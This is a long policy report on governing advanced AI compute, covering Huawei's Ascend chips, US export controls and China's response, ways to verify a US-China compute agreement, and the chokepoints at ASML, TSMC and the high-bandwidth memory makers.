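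Networking may be another cause. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its new system joins up to 8,192, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72, all of which can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's system, data for a distant chip has to cross several shared links, any of which may be congested, so speed depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to determine how much this slows the system.

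The Ascend's apparent lag behind Nvidia's chips also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI compares Huawei's best 2026 chip with Nvidia's B300, using an assumed price for the Ascend.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Peak speed per dollar (trillion operations per second) | 0.10 | 0.34 |
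| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

The two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. As with the H20, that matters most for running finished models, which is also the work for which there is the best evidence of Ascend chips in real use. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Huxiu reports that DeepSeek has also released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend hardware, which makes it easier for others to leave CUDA.

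The evidence on training is thinner. DeepSeek optimised its V4 Preview model, released in April 2026, for Ascend, but Huawei didn't say which stage of training had used its chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

A rule based on rated capacity would therefore treat an Ascend cluster as somewhat more capable than it is. If Horinger's chips ran at 20% of their rated speed instead of 30%, the run described above would take ten weeks instead of seven. Better software could also close the gap without any new chips. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could improve CANN by testing its limits and reporting failures, as American laboratories have done for CUDA, but it considers this process to be at an early stage.

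### What Washington can reach

The governance tools that worked through Nvidia do not work for Huawei's chips. Huawei controls Ascend's firmware, so no American company can add a location check to it. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so it does not cover chips that Huawei sells within China. BIS cannot obtain Huawei's sales records, and Huawei's executives will not testify before the Senate about missing shipments.

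Even counting the chips is difficult. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI's later estimate is four times as high, perhaps partly because it includes chips made with foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington also can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

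BIS has tried to put pressure on Ascend's users instead. US law claims authority over some foreign products made with American software or equipment. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance saying that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably among these products and that Huawei had probably obtained them without the required licence. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing that it is the product of an export violation, so a company that used Ascend chips in any country risked American penalties.

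The press release at first went further, stating that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might be breaking Chinese law.

The threat works only on companies that need something from the United States, such as a Malaysian cloud company that also buys from Nvidia. A Chinese state-owned company that already runs on domestic technology has little to fear. In this respect Nvidia's dominance helps Washington even against Huawei, since losing access to American chips is a severe punishment only while buyers have few alternatives. Washington can also act against the foreign companies that supply Huawei's memory and manufacturing equipment, and shortages of these have limited Ascend output more than warnings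 to users have.

### Attempts to sell Ascend abroad

Less than a week after the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.

Malaysia returned to the idea in 2026. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg report from September, said the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over national data. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, noted that Malaysia had not announced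 a decision on a supplier.

Huawei has also bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, offering 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training and another 600 for running models (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). The whole order would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. The State Department still tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi visited Cairo. At that point, in late August, Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers without completing a sale.

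A shortage of chips explains much of this. Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and by 21 September it had put the worldwide launch of its AI chips on hold because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If Huawei had exported 5% of its 2026 output, it would have shipped 75,000 chips, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. For now, few foreign customers annoyed by American rules could switch to Ascend even if they wanted to.

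### Beijing's response to Nvidia

China made its suspicion of American control over chips public on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited American legislators' calls for tracking in exported chips and unnamed US experts who, it said, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

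Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that kill switches would create single points of failure and help hackers. Chinese buyers can't easily check the denial because the firmware is proprietary. American officials also depend on Nvidia's word, but they can summon its engineers and prosecute anyone who lies to them.

Beijing then began to limit purchases, mostly through private instructions that reached the public through the press:

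- In August 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.
- In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.
- In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use domestic AI chips.
- In January 2026 customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month the government approved a first batch for a few companies.

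By the summer of 2026, few H200s were reaching Chinese customers. Sales under American licences made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July, according to a company filing cited by Huxiu. Nvidia said it would struggle to offer a competitive chip that both the American and Chinese governments would approve.

### Do governance features push buyers to Huawei?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that monitoring features drive customers to rivals. Their best evidence is the July summons, in which a Chinese regulator cited an American tracking proposal when it questioned the safety of an Nvidia chip. At the time, the proposal was not law and Nvidia had not released any tracking software.

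Beijing's later conduct suggests that tracking was a minor reason. A government worried mainly about backdoors would probably have started with the Nvidia chips already in its data centres, or demanded a technical inspection as a condition of further imports. The measures fit better with a plan to reserve customers for domestic chips. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers hooked also reportedly annoyed officials, and would have made dependence on Nvidia look dangerous even if its chips had no monitoring features.

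Chinese companies have behaved differently from their government. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell them far more chips in 2026 than BIS approved, and smugglers have found plenty of customers. Fleet Intelligence was public knowledge for most of that time, but it was optional and could not attest the H200, so this demand doesn't reliably show how buyers would react to compulsory tracking.

The dates support the rival claim that China would have built its own chips anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in August 2019, three years before the United States restricted AI chips as a class. But this timeline doesn't show that customers would have adopted the chips anyway. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lead in China to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the controls on the H20, and in August 2026 Nvidia warned investors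 that its absence was helping competitors win customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in making that argument, but DeepSeek's work on Ascend software is what one would expect if it were right.

The Ascend line would almost certainly exist without American controls, but it would probably have fewer customers and worse software. Most of the controls' effect comes from the bans on sales. Governance features can't have added much to Ascend's output so far, because Huawei already sells every Ascend chip it can make.

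Ascend chips could matter more once Huawei has chips to spare. The Ascend 960 is due in 2027, and Huawei was already looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Malaysia says it wants control over its data, which might mean avoiding American monitoring, though its government regards the choice of chip as purely commercial, according to Сизов. A buyer who wants a chip that no foreign power can monitor would still have to trust Huawei, whose firmware is no easier to inspect than Nvidia's.

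### Checking chips in two separate spheres

If neither government can make the other's vendor cooperate, they can govern all advanced compute only by agreement, and each will want proof that the other is complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could verify a deal that limited large training runs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, builds on their work to ask what could make such a deal impossible later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the limits under discussion are severe. The checks would also be useful for milder agreements.

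The first step is for each side to declare its chips and data centres. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, since a hidden one may be hard to find and many small ones can work together. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new technology. At Horinger, where the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four, an inspector with a list of serial numbers could count the chips directly.

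Inspectors would also have to establish what the chips were doing. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, which supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, 3.6 million remain unexplained. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs 123 million chip-hours, would take almost three years. If ten such sites pooled their unexplained hours over the internet, the run would take less than four months.

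A 5 per cent error in accounting for the compute of the five American hyperscalers would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is not far short of everything Chinese companies are known to own. The same percentage error in China's known stock would be about 50,000. China would therefore have reason to demand much more precise accounting from the United States than it offered in return. American officials would probably worry less about errors in China's declared stock than about chips that Huawei had never declared.

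Inspectors could verify the register by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart concede that one would be hard to create. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it couldn't usefully join a large training run, where chips have to exchange far more data.

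Neither government would accept a monitoring device that the other had designed and built in secret. An open design, like the one Petrie and colleagues proposed for their guarantee processor, lets both sides check for flaws, but the devices might not match the design. One remedy, familiar from nuclear arms control, is for the inspecting side to take apart a random selection of the devices and the host to install the rest. If one device in ten had been rigged and the inspectors dismantled 30, they would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every rigged one. The devices would attach to the server or its network connection, so Nvidia and Huawei would not have to share firmware or keys.

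Scher and Thiergart expect most of these methods to need years of research, although they think one version of the separate monitoring processor could be ready to fit to existing chips within about two years. They add that access can often replace technology. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which two governments that trust no monitoring device switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Both would lose the income from running existing models, so neither would agree to it lightly.

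Some of the obstacles are unrelated to vendors. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Other obstacles relate directly to the two arguments about Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart point out that centralising compute, for instance with export controls, reduces the number of governments that have to take part. This applies the chokepoint argument to countries instead of companies, and it carries the same risk of decoupling. Barnett also lists AI companies' influence among the things that could make states' refusal to accept verification more damaging, but considers that influence reversible. Widely scattered hardware is much harder to bring back under control than company influence.

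### The talks of September and November 2026

The United States and China have begun talking about AI at the highest level but, judging by the reported outcomes, not about any of these checks. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

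Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. The November 2024 understanding was stronger in that respect, because the White House put in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

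An incident channel can work without either side counting chips, which is probably one reason it came first. Limits on training would require much more. In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. The two countries might find it easiest to exchange lists of their largest data centres next. Each government could already check the other's list roughly by satellite, as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger, and neither would have to let anyone inside its data centres.

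## ASML, TSMC and the memory makers

Washington cannot inspect Huawei's Ascend chips or change their firmware, but it can restrict the machines and memory Huawei needs to make them. American designers depend on outside suppliers too. Nvidia competes with Google's TPUs and other custom chips, yet TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and their designers buy memory from the same three companies. If governments can act on these suppliers, they may not need a dominant chip designer to govern compute.

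### How factories make an AI chip

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The factory etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the process for each layer of the chip. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the 2025 annual report of the Dutch company that makes most of these machines. The smallest feature a machine can print is

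k₁ × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ depends on the manufacturing process. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, use 193. With a k₁ of 0.3 for both:

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

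A factory can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by splitting a layer's pattern across several exposures, but each exposure can introduce defects. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each exposure leaves 99% of the chips undamaged. With one exposure per layer, 82% of the chips end up undamaged (0.99²⁰). With three, 55% do (0.99⁶⁰).

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked to deliver data very quickly. In advanced packaging, a factory mounts these stacks and the processor side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections.

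| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate shares in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | ASML 100% |
| Advanced DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | ASML over 90% |
| Contract chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | TSMC 70% of revenue, and about 90% for the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together, with SK Hynix above half |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | TSMC most of it |

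### The Dutch refusal

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, which needed an export licence to deliver it. American officials pressed the Dutch government to block the sale, and it did so at the last minute in 2019 (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

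ASML's monopoly is much easier to police than Nvidia's. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026), while Nvidia shipped about 94,000 AI chips for each one. Fewer than ten companies buy EUV machines. Each machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, fills dozens of freight containers and costs over €200 million, so nobody can smuggle one in a mislabelled crate.

Customers also still need ASML after delivery for engineers, spare parts and software. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, and a buyer can run them for years without contacting the company.

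None of this would have kept EUV machines out of China if the Dutch government had allowed the sale. Refusing also cost relatively little in 2019, because ASML had no EUV business in China to lose.

ASML, however, already sold DUV machines to Chinese factories in large numbers. The United States restricted American chipmaking tools in October 2022, but the Dutch government did not require licences for ASML's best DUV machines until September 2023. In October 2023, the United States extended its own rules to some slightly older models, and the Dutch government took over licensing those in September 2024.

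IO+ reports that between 2024 and early 2026 Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of the DUV machines they could still get, and that over 300 are probably running in Chinese factories. Some of these machines make Huawei's Ascend chips, using several exposures per layer. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a ban on new sales leaves most of China's capacity in place.

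### ASML's lobbying and the MATCH Act

Maintenance is therefore the most disputed part of the MATCH Act, the chipmaking-equipment bill proposed for the defence package. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would itself have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to the Senate sponsors Stanciuc cites. The US government claims that authority because the machines contain American technology.

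ASML opposes the bill. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Peter Wennink, its chief executive until 2024, had said much the same about the 2023 limits.

The Dutch government has done much of the lobbying. By late June, ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The cabinet also took its case to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

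Nvidia has to persuade Washington, its own regulator, whereas ASML has the Dutch government to argue against the tighter limits Washington wants. The Dutch foreign ministry says it objects because each country should set its own export rules. It could hold that view even if ASML did not exist, so its objection doesn't prove that ASML has captured the Dutch state. Dutch critics also point to the exception Washington made for Nvidia's H200.

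ASML has a lot of revenue at stake, though estimates differ. China supplied 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, and ASML expected that share to fall to around 20% in 2026. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of sales to China are at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue that people usually cite. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

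ASML can bear the loss of a buyer better than it could have a few years ago. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that the company made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that customers repeatedly raised their forecasts of how many machines they will need. As with Nvidia, a shortage means ASML loses little by refusing one buyer.

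Dassen's warning is harder to assess. In the same month, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography makers were not a threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a Chinese factory has little reason to accept a worse domestic machine while it can buy from ASML, but would have a reason if a ban stopped those sales.

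The refusal to sell China EUV machines is the best available test of how such restrictions work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The refusal probably helped to motivate a Chinese replacement, but it also kept China without a production machine for more than six years. A servicing ban might buy less time, because Chinese engineers already have DUV machines to take apart and copy. Complying with a ban would also expose ASML to heavy penalties under decrees China adopted in 2026, which target foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

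### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American restrictions took effect. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The processor reportedly matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with links to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

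A foundry sees more of a chip than anyone except its designer. TSMC had the full layout of Sophgo's chip and had made the first Ascend 910 for Huawei before the ban, so its engineers could compare the two. But they could not tell from the layout who would end up with the chips, and an outside laboratory found the problem only after delivery.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon, for Huawei's front companies. The later Ascend 910C contains two dies and rates at about 0.76 of an H100:

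2 million ÷ 2 × 0.76 = 760,000 H100-equivalents

If a quarter of the chips failed during packaging, the total would be 570,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. One manufacturer's failure to identify its customer may therefore have given China roughly as much computing power as all smugglers combined. A small foundry could have been just as careless, but would have lacked the capacity to make 2 million advanced dies.

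Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A $1 billion penalty would be about 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue. A threat to ban its exports would be even less credible than a threat to ban Nvidia's, because a ban would leave Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD without their manufacturer.

BIS changed the foundries' duties in January 2025. Under its new rule, officials presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The presumption does not apply if the chip's designer has a temporary authorisation or is on an approved list, which included Nvidia, AMD and Google from the start. It also does not apply if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

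The transistor test is a sensible response to the Sophgo case. A foundry can easily be wrong about who owns a customer, but it can estimate how many transistors a die has from its area and the manufacturing process. The limit applies to the whole package, so a designer cannot avoid it by splitting a processor into small dies. When another company does the packaging, BIS has to rely on that company as well.

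The rule also spares foundries from investigating the big American designers and lets them concentrate on customers nobody has vetted. But its effect depends on enforcement, and in August 2026 a House member was still calling on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

TSMC meets one of Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper better than Nvidia does, because a company that TSMC turns away has almost nowhere else to get an advanced chip made, while a company on Nvidia's "no sell" list can try a reseller. TSMC was weak at detecting violations, but a government can improve detection with inspections and independent teardowns.

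### Memory as a limit on Huawei

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. Reports of the plan had circulated for months, and Chinese buyers stocked up. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung before the ban. An Ascend 910C uses eight, so the stock was enough for

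13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips.

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up its stock of memory around the end of 2025. It thought CXMT, China's leading memory maker, might produce 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be six times that number. Newer Ascends may explain part of the gap, since Huawei has announced memory of its own design for them. Stocks or production that SemiAnalysis missed may also contribute.

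If Epoch AI is right, the memory limit has not reduced Ascend production nearly as much as SemiAnalysis expected. Huawei sold out of the 910C and postponed exporting it, so something is still holding production back, but the cause could be poor yields at SMIC or a shortage of memory. Beijing evidently thinks the limit matters, since the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax it as part of a trade deal.

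Buyers have found ways around the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that companies in one supply chain had attached HBM to a cheap processor with weak solder, so that the package could pass as an unrestricted product and the buyer could remove the memory afterwards.

The limit on memory sales does not depend on a monopoly. Three companies make almost all the HBM outside China, and the limit could cover all of them because Micron is American and the two Korean firms use American equipment. For a ban on sales, having one supplier instead of three matters less than whether all the suppliers have to obey the same government or its allies.

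### What suppliers can count and what they cannot see

TSMC's records could give officials an independent check on the chip designers. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, holds about 60 complete dies the size of an H100. If TSMC reported processing 10,000 wafers of these dies for one designer, officials would expect about 600,000 dies, less those with defects. A designer that declared only 300,000 chips would have to explain the difference. HBM deliveries would provide another check, because each model of chip uses a fixed number of stacks.

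A government could also tell TSMC to refuse to make any large AI chip without an approved security block. Regulating this one manufacturer would reach Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC could check that the block was in the layout, but it would struggle to tell whether the designer had connected it properly, and it could not sign the firmware. Mechanisms like Nvidia's firmware and its Fleet Intelligence tracking software would still need the designer's cooperation.

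After a chip leaves the packaging plant, its manufacturer has no reason to know where it goes. To TSMC, every GB300 that Megaspeed reportedly imported in November 2025 could have looked like part of a legitimate order from Nvidia. Ansari argues more broadly that export controls depend on someone being able to verify the final user, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting the same compute, but don't themselves provide these abilities.

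The suppliers know even less than the chip vendor about what a chip is computing. A foundry cannot tell a processor that will train a dangerous model from an identical one that will recommend videos. It can cap the total supply of chips, but a government that used a cap to stop one training run would have to deprive everyone else of chips too.

### How long the concentration might last

Barnett argues that governments can track new AI chips because only a few factories make them, and because memory and EUV machines also come from a few suppliers. Barnett considers this considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. By that reasoning, delay makes governance harder even if the supply chain stays the same, because controls at the factory can't reach chips that have already left it. Nvidia alone is adding almost 6 million chips in 2026 to a world stock of roughly 20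 million.

Barnett thinks that if production spread to many more suppliers, the ability to track it would be difficult to recover. This could happen, for example, if a new manufacturing method did not need today's enormous factories. Barnett calls that speculative and unlikely soon, since new processes have historically taken decades to mature.

A complete Chinese supply chain is the nearer possibility. It would need enough domestic HBM and either a working EUV machine or much better DUV yields, and China is working on all three. The export limits slow this effort by withholding equipment, but they also speed it up by guaranteeing customers to Chinese suppliers. The evidence so far suggests that they have slowed EUV development more than they have sped it up, but their net effect on memory is less certain.

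Spreading advanced chip production among American allies would do less damage to compute governance. If Samsung and Intel took half of TSMC's advanced business, officials would have three foundries to supervise instead of one, all within reach of American law. TSMC's factories in Arizona add sites to inspect but no new company to supervise.

Ansari warns that features that take years to develop, such as on-chip metering, may arrive too late to benefit from the concentration. Starting the research early would help, but governments would have to pay for it before knowing whether they wanted to use the result.

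More efficient training could make the concentration less useful even if it lasted. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. TSMC would still know how many chips it had made, but many more companies would own enough of them for that run.
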